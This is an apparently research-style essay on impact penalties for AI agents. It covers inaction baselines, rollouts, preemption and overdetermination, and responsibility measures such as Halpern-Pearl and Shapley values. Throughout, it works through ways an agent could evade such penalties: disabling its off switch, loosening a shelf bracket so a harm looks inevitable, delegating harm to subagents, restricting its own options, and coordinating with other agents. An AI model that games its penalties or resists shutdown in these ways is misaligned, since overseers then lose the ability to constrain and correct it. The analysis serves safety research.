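When a penalty measures options, a backup that is merely possible also lowers it, as a real one would. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at step 1 secures that reward forever, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 with the $\gamma$ of 0.996 that they used. If the agent does nothing at step 1, it is on course for shutdown but could still disable the switch at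 step 2, so the attainable reward is only 1 lower, and the penalty is 1 instead of 250. If the agent would otherwise have stayed idle, its survival depends on disabling the switch, but the one-step comparison barely registers this dependence. Inaction rollouts correct this by assuming that the agent keeps doing nothing.

The penalty also depends on how finely the room's states are described. Suppose the description distinguishes ten ways for the vase to lie in pieces, none of which can turn into another. If the bracket is sound, a robot that breaks the vase loses ten of the eleven states it could have reached. If the bracket is failing, the baseline ends in the one arrangement of pieces that the falling shelf leaves, and the robot makes only that arrangement unreachable. It is then penalized for one lost state instead of ten, and in that state the vase is also broken.

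### Differences in timing

The other qualification concerns outcomes that would have happened anyway, but later. With the discounted rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues, the price of a broken vase depends on how far the robot was ahead of the shelf. If the vase breaks one step after the robot's act, and the shelf would have broken it $k$ steps after that, the weights add up to

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^j = \gamma\,(1-\gamma^k).$$

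With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty rises from about 0.01 for a lead of one step to 0.09 for ten steps and 0.63 for a hundred. A penalty that ignored timing would be useless over long periods, because every vase eventually breaks. Turner and colleagues use a single comparison at step 9, which is cruder because it gives the full penalty if the shelf would have fallen after step 9 and none if it would have fallen before.

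Future-task rewards are also sensitive to timing, though less obviously, because the bonus for the last state has much more weight than the others. Suppose the robot finishes its task at step 5, just after the vase breaks and just before the shelf would have landed on it. The reference agent starts in a room where the vase is still whole. If it is close enough to grab the vase before the shelf lands, it can then do any task that needs a vase, and the robot loses its bonus for all of those tasks. If the robot does the same thing to the vase but finishes one step later, it loses almost nothing, because the vase is broken in the baseline as well.

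A designer cannot choose a positive $\gamma$ that makes the penalty for a one-step lead as large as the penalty for an ordinary breakage. The formula gives $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ for a one-step lead, which is never more than 0.25, while the penalty for an ordinary breakage is $\gamma$. The first approaches the second only as $\gamma$ goes to zero and both penalties vanish. If the shelf would have broken the vase at the same step as the robot, the penalty is zero for every $\gamma$.

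## Harm the agent does that would have happened anyway

Under an inaction baseline, an agent receives little or no penalty for a harm that something else was about to cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. At every point on the road, the car would crash if the agent did nothing. A crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while it drives.

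In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two camps that are close together, but it cannot tell which is which. One holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone's software considers only what is best for the refugees. They will certainly die if it holds fire, whereas a bomb might hit the rebels, so it drops the bomb, which kills the refugees. They would have died either way, but Beckers and colleagues have the intuition that the drone harmed them. This is late preemption, because only the refugees' deaths stop the rebels from killing them.

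The rebels in the drone example are a real backup, since they will attack unless somebody stops them. The crash that would have spilled the coffee exists only in the baseline, because the agent was never going to stop steering. The spill does depend on how the agent drove, since more careful driving would have kept the coffee in the cup. The penalty leaves it out only because it compares driving with doing nothing. The coffee example is therefore an objection to using the noop as the alternative, and only the drone example challenges counterfactual dependence itself.

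### How the penalty shrinks as the backup gets closer

The room with two vases shows how quickly the penalty shrinks under the stepwise inaction baseline with full inaction rollouts and undiscounted relative reachability. The robot smashes the left vase, which the shelf would have smashed $m$ steps later. Until then the robot could have carried the vase to safety, so it could still have reached every state in which that vase is whole. Let $L$ be the share of states that the robot can no longer reach once it breaks the vase, which is 0.5 in this room if we ignore the shelf's position.

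The comparison $k$ steps ahead has a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, as before. The difference is $L$ for the first $m$ comparisons, from $k = 0$ to $k = m-1$. After that the vase is broken in both rollouts and the difference is zero. The penalty, before multiplying by $\beta$, is therefore

$$L\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k = L\,(1-\gamma^m).$$

The vase breaks at once here, so the formula lacks the extra factor of $\gamma$ that appeared when the vase took a step to fall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it gives these values:

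| Steps until the shelf would have fallen | $1-\gamma^m$ | Penalty with $L = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| never | 1 | 0.50 |

The robot is in effect penalized for the $m$ steps during which the vase would still have been whole. There are fewer of these steps as the backup gets closer, and none at $m = 0$.

This can change what the robot does. If $\beta$ is 10 and walking through the vase saves time worth 1 in reward, the robot goes around the vase when the bracket is sound, because the penalty for breaking the vase is 5. It also goes around if the shelf is due to fall in three steps, because the penalty is about 1.36. If the shelf is due to fall in two steps, the penalty is only 0.95, so the robot walks through the vase.

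Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 would raise the penalty for breaking a vase one step before it would have broken anyway from a tenth to half that of an ordinary breakage, but delayed harm would then count for almost nothing. If the robot set a vase rolling towards an edge ten steps away, the breakage would have a weight of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, compared with 0.35 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

The initial inaction baseline spreads the penalty out. Without rollouts, the robot pays $L$ at each of the $m$ steps before the shelf would have fallen and nothing afterwards. If the robot runs indefinitely and discounts its future rewards by the same $\gamma$, the total is

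$$L\,\frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma},$$

compared with $L/(1-\gamma)$ for a vase that nothing else threatened. The ratio is again $1-\gamma^m$, so switching between the two baselines does not make hastened harm any more expensive relative to ordinary harm. The results differ in short runs. If the run ends 20 steps after the breakage and every step counts equally, a lead of ten steps costs half as much as an ordinary breakage, and a shelf due after the end of the run has no effect on the penalty.

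We can also apply the formula to the two published examples if we assume some timings and set $\gamma$ to 0.99. If the car would leave the road three steps after the agent stopped steering, the penalty for spilling the coffee is 3% of what it would be in a parked car. If the rebels would have killed the refugees in ten steps, the drone's penalty is about 10% of the penalty for killing people whom nobody else threatened.

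### The defence from decision theory

One defence of these low penalties is that a penalty exists to guide choices, so it should ignore whatever the choice cannot change. Causal decision theory supports this. It recommends the act that would have the best expected results, and in its simplest version the value of an act $A$ is

$$U(A) = \sum_{O} P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O)\, V(O),$$

where $P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O)$ is the chooser's probability that outcome $O$ would come about if they did $A$, and $V(O)$ is how much they value $O$. Despite the theory's name, the formula does not mention actual causes. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, argues that all the founders of the theory accepted versions based on counterfactuals.

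Gallow discusses a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden. You want a window broken, and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will deflect the other one and break the window. If the broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort of throwing subtracts 1, throwing is worth 9 and not throwing is worth 10, so you should not throw. If you counted only the results that you cause, you would compare 9 with 0 and throw the rock needlessly.

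The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose the vase is worth 5 to its owner, the shelf is certain to break it in a moment, and going around it takes the robot extra time worth 1. The total loss is 5 if the robot walks through the vase and 6 if it goes around, because the shelf breaks the vase anyway. A penalty of 5 for producing the breakage would make the robot take the detour, which benefits nobody.

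This is a good argument when the backup is certain and there are only two options. Gallow stipulates both in the window case, and notes that if you could throw at an angle that saved the window, you would have some control over whether it broke. A robot often has such a third option. If it could push the vase out of the shelf's path for a loss of 1, the formula would rank that act higher, since losing 1 is better than losing 5. The penalty does not reflect this, because it compares each act with the noop, not with the other acts. Under a truncated measure, the penalty is zero for saving the vase and close to zero for breaking it, so the robot does whichever is quicker. A defender could answer that a penalty is meant to prevent side effects, and that designers who want rescues should reward them. That is reasonable, but then a low penalty does not show that breaking the vase was among the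 robot's best options.

### Mistaken beliefs about the backup

The probabilities in the formula are the chooser's own, so an agent with false beliefs can follow the theory perfectly and still do avoidable damage. An impact penalty has the same weakness, because the software has to predict the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using a perfect model of the environment to predict the outcome of each noop, so they did not test how the penalty performs when the predictions are wrong.

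The software does more harm by wrongly predicting that the shelf will fall at the next step than by wrongly predicting that it will stay up. The first error reduces the robot's penalty for breaking the vase from 0.5 to 0.05. This removes the protection the penalty was supposed to provide, and the owner loses a vase they would have kept. The second error leads the robot to take an unnecessary detour, which usually wastes only a little time.

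Such a mistake can also be hard to discover, because nobody observes the baseline. The owner of the room may notice that the shelf is still on the wall, but after the bombing it may be impossible to find out whether the rebels would have attacked. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these penalties, explicitly assumes that the agent does not tamper with its own model of the world to cheat on the comparison. Without that assumption, an agent could lower its penalty by adopting a model in which disaster is always about to strike.

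A penalty based on causal production requires information about the process the agent is carrying out, such as where its arm is and what it touches, which cameras and sensors can often provide. The but-for test also requires information about the backup process that would have caused the harm anyway, which the agent's own act prevents from finishing. False beliefs could spoil either penalty, so the advantage of causal production is practical, and it is greatest when the backup would depend on what other people decide to do.

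### Backups that are only probable

Uncertainty about the backup does not by itself count against the defence. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the shelf will fall at the next step and a 20% chance that it will never fall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected penalty for breaking the vase is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14.$$

This penalty is larger than when the shelf is certain to fall and smaller than when it is certain to stay up, as it should be in an expected-value calculation.

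A medical example shows that the result also depends on what the designer compares. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

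They explain the preference by applying a but-for test to each patient, with no treatment as the default. Everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of these would have recovered untreated, so the probability that it harms a patient is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The other half would have died of the disease. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, reply that Treatment 2 caused those deaths too, because it killed the patients before the disease could, and so put the probability of harm at 0.2.

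| Comparison with no treatment | Harm from Treatment 1 | Harm from Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall death rates | none | none |
| But-for test for each patient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Actual cause of each death | 0 | 0.2 |

Lindner and colleagues suggest that impact penalties compare probabilities instead of individual courses of events when the surroundings are chaotic. But both treatments reduce the death rate from 50% to 20%, so a penalty for raising the probability of death would be zero even for a treatment that kills one patient in five.

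The value in the second row is hard to establish from data. A clinical trial would show that 20% of patients die with Treatment 2 and 50% die without treatment, but not whether the treatment kills the same people the disease would have killed. The but-for harm is 0 if all of them are the same people and 0.2 if none are. The value of 0.1 assumes the two risks are independent. The third row does not need this assumption, but it still requires establishing that the treatment, not the disease, caused each death.

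If the doctors' preference is reasonable, how a death comes about can matter to a choice. Hall noted that someone can care about who produces an outcome and still decide by dependence, so the defender can include who or what killed the patient in the outcome $O$. A designer could likewise include "the robot's arm broke the vase" in the description of the state. The penalty would still test for dependence, but the software would have to determine whether the arm broke the vase, which is a question about production. The defence shows how a choice should be connected to its outcomes, but not that the outcomes should leave out who produced them.

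### Responsibility after the event

Developers or regulators might also want to use the recorded penalties to work out what an agent did wrong. Gallow explains why a measure suited to choosing actions may not work for this. Control over an outcome depends on whether your choice affects it, while responsibility depends on what you caused. In the window case, you have no control over whether the window breaks, but if you throw and your rock breaks it, you deserve the blame and ought to pay for the repair.

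The record of an inaction-based penalty would therefore mislead an investigator. The drone's log would show a small penalty for the bombing, and perhaps a larger one for an ordinary flight that disturbed something nobody else was about to disturb. If two agents smashed a vase at the same moment, their logs might show no penalty for either.

Richens and colleagues use the plain but-for test for the treatments, but they also find it inadequate here. In one of their cases, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. They hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs, and so judge that Alice harmed Bob. Halpern's definition of actual causation handles preemption in the same way.

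A designer could use one measure for training and another for investigating incidents, but the two uses may be hard to keep separate. If a developer retrains an agent whenever investigators hold it responsible for an incident, the second measure also shapes the agent's choices. The agent then has a reason to take a detour around a vase that would have broken anyway.

### Replacing the noop with a safer default

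For the coffee example, Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road. In that baseline, the car stays on the road and the coffee stays in the cup, so the agent receives the full penalty for the spill. But "follow the road" applies only to driving, and they note that it is hard to define a suitable default that does not depend on the task.

Naiff and Goel extend the problem to any task that takes a series of actions and becomes dangerous if the agent suddenly stops. Lindner and colleagues observe that doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but not for a system that has to keep steering. The initial inaction baseline can also be unsafe, for example if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe and use it as the default,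 but this takes time and is not always possible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that designers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks.

Inaction rollouts cause a similar problem, because a robot that jumps cannot count on being able to land properly. Lindner and colleagues propose letting the agent continue with its current policy in the rollout that follows its act. This change alone would not solve the coffee problem, because the baseline rollout would still end in a crash and the coffee would be spilled in both rollouts. If the agent resumed driving in both, after its act in one and after a single noop in the other, the coffee would stay in the cup in the noop rollout, as long as the noop did not send the car off the road.

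In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Turner suggests training a simpler, "dumber" policy and using it in place of the noop at each step. The penalty would then measure departures from what normally happens. The designer would not have to write the default by hand, but would still have to decide what to train the simpler policy on. In the same discussion, Krakovna argues against defining the baseline as what should happen, because this usually requires human input for each environment.

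Whatever default a designer chooses, the agent is not penalized for harm that the default would also have done. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a very rare allergic reaction, much worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines and the guidelines recommend the medicine, the prescription matches the default and counts as harmless. If the default is no treatment, a hospital that refused to treat anyone would count as harming nobody. They therefore compare outcomes with a default level of well-being instead of a default action.

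A safer default would not help with the drone, because holding fire is already the cautious choice and the refugees die in that baseline too. For the drone to receive the full penalty for killing them, the designer would need a default that saves them, such as warning the camp. But the drone would then receive almost the same penalty for flying past as for dropping the bomb.

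## Defaults and backups that the agent creates itself

The agent had no part in creating the failing bracket or the rebels' plan. But an agent's own earlier act can also make a harm the default. A baseline that branches off after that act already includes the harm, so the agent is not penalized for carrying it out or letting it happen.

### Running the red light

In a post published as Vika, Krakovna describes an agent that has to drive along a straight road from A to B and gets its reward when it reaches B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps rolling at the same speed unless the agent does something. On the way there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing. The penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline with inaction rollouts.

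1. At A, the agent accelerates. In the rollout from the moving car, nobody brakes and the car hits the pedestrian. In the rollout from the parked car, the pedestrian is unharmed. The agent therefore receives the penalty for the collision at this step.
2. At the light, doing nothing lets the car roll on into the pedestrian. The actual state and the baseline are then the same, so the penalty is zero.
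3. If the agent brakes instead, the pedestrian lives, which is a departure from the baseline. An absolute deviation measure penalizes this departure. A truncated one may not, but the agent still loses time.

Suppose the collision is a deviation of 1, $\beta$ is 20 and reaching B is worth 30. Running the light gives $30 - 20 = 10$. Stopping gives $30 - 20 - 20 = -10$ under the absolute measure, or 10 minus the loss from the delay under the truncated one. The agent therefore runs the light under either measure. If reaching B were worth only 10, the agent would never leave A, although a careful driver could make the trip without hurting anyone. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car is still parked at A in the comparison world. Ignoring the car's own change of place, and with reaching B again worth 30, running the light is then worth 10 and stopping is worth 30.

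The fault lies in the first step, where the rollout includes no braking by the agent. The penalty for accelerating is the same whatever the agent does later, so it gives the agent no reason to drive carefully afterwards. Lindner and colleagues describe the same fault with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it.

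### Loosening the bracket

Only one process threatens the pedestrian. An agent can also set up a second process, so that a harm it wants to do would happen anyway.

In this version of the vase example, the shelf's bracket is sound. The robot gets a reward of 10 for passing the spot where the vase stands, a broken vase is a deviation of 1, nothing else counts as a deviation, and $\beta$ is 20. Walking through the vase would score $10 - 20 = -10$, so the robot stays where it is. If it has a screwdriver, however, it can loosen the bracket so that the shelf will fall $m$ steps later, wait, and walk through the vase at the step when the shelf is due to land. The shelf is then a preempted backup that the robot created itself.

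The table compares four penalties. The full rollouts are undiscounted here and compare only final outcomes. The initial inaction baseline applies its penalty once, at the end of the run.

| Design | Penalty for loosening the bracket | Penalty for breaking the vase | Reward minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stepwise, full rollouts | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| Stepwise, rollouts of $k$ steps, with $m > k$ | 0 | 0 | 10 |
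| Initial inaction | 0 | 20 | −10 |

Without rollouts, the robot gets no penalty for loosening the bracket, because the vase is still whole at the next step. It also gets no penalty for breaking the vase, because the shelf would have broken it at that step anyway. When the robot loosens the bracket, a full rollout includes the shelf's later fall, but a short rollout ends before the shelf falls. Under the initial inaction baseline, nobody has touched the bracket, so the vase is whole in the comparison world.

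The two designs that prevent the trick give the robot different incentives once the bracket is loose. With full rollouts, the robot has already been penalized and gains nothing by tightening the bracket again. An absolute measure would penalize it another 20 for saving the vase. With the initial inaction baseline, the robot hasn't been penalized yet and can avoid the penalty by tightening the bracket.

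Discounting the rollouts looks as if it should reopen the loophole, since a distant harm then counts for less. With the weights that Krakovna and colleagues use, loosening the bracket adds a deviation of $\gamma^m$ instead of 1. If the robot breaks the vase $n$ steps after loosening the bracket, while the shelf is still due to fall, that adds $1-\gamma^{m-n}$. Discounted back to the moment when the robot loosens the bracket, the total is

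$$\gamma^m + \gamma^n\,(1-\gamma^{m-n}) = \gamma^n,$$

exactly the discounted deviation for breaking the vase at that time without a backup. The robot saves nothing. This holds only if the agent discounts its rewards at the same rate as the rollouts. If training simply adds up the rewards and penalties, the whole trick costs $20\gamma^m$, which falls below the reward of 10 once the delay reaches 7 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$.

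Short rollouts are harder to defend. Turner and colleagues found that the length of their rollouts made no difference as long as it covered the relevant interaction with the environment. A designer who knows how long the delays are can easily meet that condition, but an agent that can choose the delay can make it longer than any fixed cut-off.

### Where the comparison branches off

Structural equations show why the branching point matters. Let $L = 1$ if the robot loosens the bracket, $A = 1$ if it walks into the vase, and $B = 1$ if the vase breaks. The shelf falls only if the robot loosens the bracket, so $B = \max(A, L)$. In the actual run, $A = L = 1$.

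- The stepwise baseline without rollouts changes only the latest act: $[A \leftarrow 0]\,B = 1$, so the penalty is zero.
- The initial inaction baseline changes both acts: $[A \leftarrow 0,\, L \leftarrow 0]\,B = 0$, so the penalty applies.
- A full rollout at the time of the loosening sets $A$ to 0 in both worlds and changes only $L$. The vase breaks in one and survives in the other, so the penalty applies.

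Changing only $L$ and leaving $A$ at 1 would also make no difference. The breakage depends on the robot's two acts together, but on neither act separately. A but-for test that changes one act at a time and holds the others fixed can therefore miss the agent's effect. The initial inaction baseline removes the backup the robot made, but it still includes any backup that was there from the start, such as a bracket that was already failing.

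A backup that other people supply because the agent exists is harder to classify. Suppose office staff learn that an agent will be tidying their shared drive, and set up a nightly script to clear away whatever it leaves. The agent then deletes a folder that the script would have deleted that night. If the baseline is a world where the agent is running but has always been idle, the staff have still set up the script, so the agent receives almost no penalty for the deletion. If the baseline is a world where nobody ever switched the agent on, there is no script, and the agent receives the full penalty. But under this second baseline it would also receive the full penalty if it sat idle while the script deleted the folder, which gives it a reason to interfere with the script. Most people would hold the staff responsible for the script and the agent for its own deletion, and neither baseline assigns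 responsibility that way.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest limiting such reactions by keeping the AI in a sealed box, so that people cannot see whether it is active. Any visible effect would then come from the AI's decisions rather than its existence. This could work for a research system that reports to a few people, but not for an assistant whose users have to know it is there.

### Preferences that change over time

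The penalty counts the collision as a loss of 20 before the car sets off, but as no loss once the car is moving. In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong says the example shows that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. He defines an agent as time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. This is a defect except in special cases such as games against other players, because an agent with unchanging preferences can trust itself to choose well later.

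Armstrong's own example uses attainable utility in a grid world. A robot gets its reward at a blue button, and the penalty measures how much each move changes its ability to reach a red button, which it gets no reward for pressing. In a small version, the robot walks 8 squares east to the blue button. The red button is 3 squares south of the path's midpoint, so the robot starts 7 steps from it, comes within 3, and ends 7 steps away again. Reaching the red button in $d$ steps is worth $\gamma^d$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first half of the walk raises this value from 0.48 to 0.73 and the second half lowers it back to 0.48, so the penalties add up to 0.50, or 0.36 after discounting the later ones.

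Now suppose the robot can disable its ability to move south for the next 12 turns without using up any time, and that it was never going to move south anyway. Once it does this, it would need at least 15 turns to reach the red button, which is worth 0.21, so it receives a single penalty of 0.27. It receives no further penalty as it walks, because from anywhere on the path it could still get into position before the 12 turns are up, so no step changes when it could reach the button.

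The robot lowers its penalty by changing the what-if comparison without changing its behaviour, much as loosening the bracket changes what would happen to the vase. Armstrong found that the starting-state and initial inaction baselines can also give an agent an incentive to restrict its own future actions, and traced this incentive to deviation measures that depend on the best the agent could do. The incentive disappears if the measure depends only on the state of the world, such as whether the vase is whole, but the robot can still use the bracket to lower its penalty under the stepwise baseline.

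### Subagents

An agent can also build a subagent, a separate machine that pursues the same goal, and leave the harmful act to it. In *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, Armstrong points out that under the stepwise baseline, an agent that takes the noop at every step never deviates from its baseline. Once the subagent is running, the original agent can do nothing forever and receive no penalty, whatever the subagent does. The agent can be penalized only for the steps it takes to build the subagent.

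Krakovna replies in the comments that inaction rollouts are meant to catch this, because they compare a future in which the subagent is active with one in which nobody built it. They fail in Armstrong's example because the auxiliary reward is for the agent itself pressing the red button, and the subagent does not need to press it. A designer could choose auxiliary rewards that the subagent's activity would affect. Armstrong answers that the penalty for building the subagent would also have to be larger than the penalty for other useful plans, and that a capable subagent could control its effects finely enough to keep the penalty small.

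They agree that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. Krakovna adds that an agent might build a subagent to reduce its total penalty. On a winding road, rollouts can penalize the agent for every turn of the wheel, since the car would crash without it. A single penalty for building a subagent that steers could be smaller than the combined penalties for steering.

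Under the initial inaction baseline, whether an agent can avoid a penalty by using a subagent depends on the deviation measure. If the measure is based on the state of the world, as with Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables, a broken vase counts no matter which machine broke it. If it is based on the agent's own abilities, then according to Naiff and Goel's summary, a penalty for losing abilities still works, but the agent can avoid a penalty for gaining them by giving the new abilities to a subagent. This workaround fails if the agent controls the subagent once the subagent starts to act, because the subagent's abilities then count as the agent's own.

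### What trained agents have done

All these exploits come from derivations from the formulas or from worked examples, not from observed behaviour. The grid worlds of Krakovna and colleagues test for interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the amount of damage, but none lets the agent arrange a backup for a harm it plans to cause. In the nearest result from training, by Turner and colleagues, a learning agent with no rollouts to register the delayed effect disabled its off switch to reach its goal, and stopped doing so only when the penalty's weight was above 1. This confirms that agents exploit a penalty that misses delayed effects, but not that they would discover a two-stage plan such as loosening the bracket. Such a plan is harder to find by trial and error because the first stage brings no reward by itself, though an agent that plans ahead with a good model would not have to find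 it that way.

Designers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it for a side-effect penalty, partly because this baseline guarantees a penalty of zero for not acting. The subagent argument relies on the same guarantee.

### Possible remedies

Vika proposes returning to the initial inaction baseline and using the task reward to counter the offsetting that this baseline encourages. The agent would receive reward in every state where the task remains done, for example as long as the rescued vase is whole, so it would lose reward by undoing its work. It could still close the door or stop at the light. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent the agent from undoing the task may also lead it to ignore the harmful side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have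 no state that counts as finished. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Naiff and Goel add that the baseline becomes more dangerous over time, because people may have come to rely on changes that the agent made long ago and now has a reason to reverse.

For tasks with occasional rewards, the same post suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns one. In the red-light example, the only reward is at B, so the baseline still has the car parked at A when the agent reaches the light, and stopping is the better choice. But each restart makes whatever the agent has set up so far part of the baseline. If the robot loosens the bracket, earns a reward for some other errand and then walks through the vase, the new baseline includes the falling shelf. Krakovna therefore keeps inaction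 rollouts at each restart, which have to be long enough to reach the shelf's fall. If the agent earned a small reward for every metre driven, the baseline would restart at every step and be close to the stepwise baseline.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to separate the consequences of reaching the goal from everything else the agent has changed. The agent would have to leave those consequences in place but could undo its other changes, so it could tighten the bracket without a penalty. They limit the proposal to tasks with a definite goal and a known causal graph.

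If the penalty is based on the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the robot is penalized 20 for walking into the vase. Walking into it counts as a cause of the breakage because we can hold fixed that the shelf never landed on a whole vase. Loosening the bracket does not count as a cause, because the shelf fell too late. If the robot instead lets the shelf break the vase, loosening the bracket passes the but-for test and the penalty is again 20. The robot is penalized once for the vase in either case, and the delay it chooses does not change the amount.

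This penalty would also apply if the bracket had been failing all along, so the robot would again take a pointless detour around a vase that was going to break anyway. A designer who wants to disregard only the backups that the agent created has to identify them by asking whether the shelf would have fallen if the robot had done nothing since the start. The initial inaction baseline already includes that comparison, without a search for actual causes. Actual causation works better in the office example, where the designer can use it to count the agent's deletion of the folder without deciding whether the staff's script belongs in the baseline.

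## Harms with several sufficient or many small causes

An agent's harm can also escape a penalty because other agents are doing the same thing. Suppose two robots' arms hit the vase at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. This is symmetric overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate together and each is sufficient on its own. If either robot had done nothing, the other would still have broken the vase. The inaction baseline for each robot therefore includes a broken vase, and neither robot receives a penalty.

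Both robots produce the damage on Hall's analysis. When one robot acts alone, its arm moves, strikes the vase and breaks it, and each robot completes this same series when they act together. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the two acts together are the cause and each is part of it, as with the lightning and the arsonist's match that burned down the forest. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition, so a penalty based on it would have to cover parts of causes too.

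Intuition is less help here than in cases of preemption. Lewis had no clear intuition about overdetermination and was willing to let the best overall theory decide. McDonnell explains the uncertainty with a firing squad of eight, each of whom fires a deadly shot. Every member contributes to the death, as the eight bullet holes show, but only the squad as a whole makes the difference between the prisoner's living and dying.

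A but-for penalty can reward the robots for acting together. Suppose, as before, that the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 to each robot and that a robot that breaks the vase alone loses 5 as a penalty. The table gives the first robot's score, then the second's.

| | Second robot goes around | Second robot walks through |
|---|---|---|
| First robot goes around | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
| First robot walks through | −4, 0 | 1, 1 |

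Neither robot gains by changing course alone if both go around the vase or if both walk through it, but both score higher if they walk through. A robot that thinks the other will walk through with probability $q$ expects a score of $1 - 5(1-q)$ from doing the same, which is positive when $q$ is above 0.8. Robots that learn by trial and error might never discover that walking through together scores higher, because a robot that walks through alone scores −4. Two copies of one program are more likely to discover it, since they tend to try the same thing at the same time.

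### Ten agents and a threshold of six

Some harms require several contributors, but fewer than actually take part. Suppose ten agents each send a burst of requests to a clinic's booking server, which crashes if at least six bursts arrive at once. Let $A_i = 1$ if agent $i$ sends its burst. The server crashes when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i \ge 6.$$

The but-for test gives each agent a share of 0, because the server would still receive nine bursts without it.

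Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an act comes to passing the but-for test. They define its degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. If the act is not a cause, the degree is 0. The crash depends on a given agent only if exactly five others also send their bursts. Nine others did, so four of them would have to hold back, and the agent's degree of responsibility is $1/5$. In Chockler and Halpern's own example, each voter in an election won 11–0 has a degree of $1/6$, while each winning voter in a 6–5 election has a degree of 1.

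Their definition extends the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, but the modified version also gives $1/5$, by a different calculation. Any five agents could prevent the crash by holding back, but four could not, so every group of five is a cause. Dividing one by the size of that group gives $1/5$.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result among the participants. Imagine that the ten agents join one at a time in a random order, and assign the crash to the agent whose burst brings the server down. That is always the sixth to join. For a given agent to be sixth, five of the other nine must come before it and four after, which has the probability

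$$\binom{9}{5}\,\frac{5!\,4!}{10!} = \frac{9!}{10!} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

The three measures change differently as the number of contributors grows.

| Agents that contribute | But-for share | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 8 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/10 |

Only the Shapley values always add up to one crash. The degrees of responsibility add up to 6 with six contributors and to 2 with ten. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that these degrees do not behave like probabilities, although they lie between 0 and 1. Under the but-for penalty, if there are exactly six contributors, each agent receives the full penalty for the crash. If a seventh joins, none of the seven is penalized, so the six have a reason to recruit another agent.

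The degree of responsibility may be more useful for diagnosis than for setting penalties. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, since a degree of $1/3$ means that a system can survive the failure of any two components. Similarly, an investigator can infer from a degree of $1/5$ that correcting four of the agents would not have prevented the crash. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) adds that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people divide responsibility.

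### The chance of being decisive

Agents often have to act before they know how many others will. If each of the other nine contributes independently with probability $p$, the chance that exactly five do, which makes the remaining agent decisive, is

$$\binom{9}{5}\,p^5(1-p)^4 = 126\,p^5(1-p)^4.$$

This is about 0.25 for $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0006 for $p = 0.95$. A penalty for the expected but-for effect is therefore about 400 times smaller in the second case, even though the crash is then almost certain.

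Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty with a degree of blame, an agent's expected degree of responsibility given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds live bullets but not which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of $1/10$. Similarly, we can calculate the expected share of the crash for an agent that sends its burst to the server, using the Shapley value to divide the crash among the agents that contribute.

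| Expected value before acting | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.36 | 0.23 |
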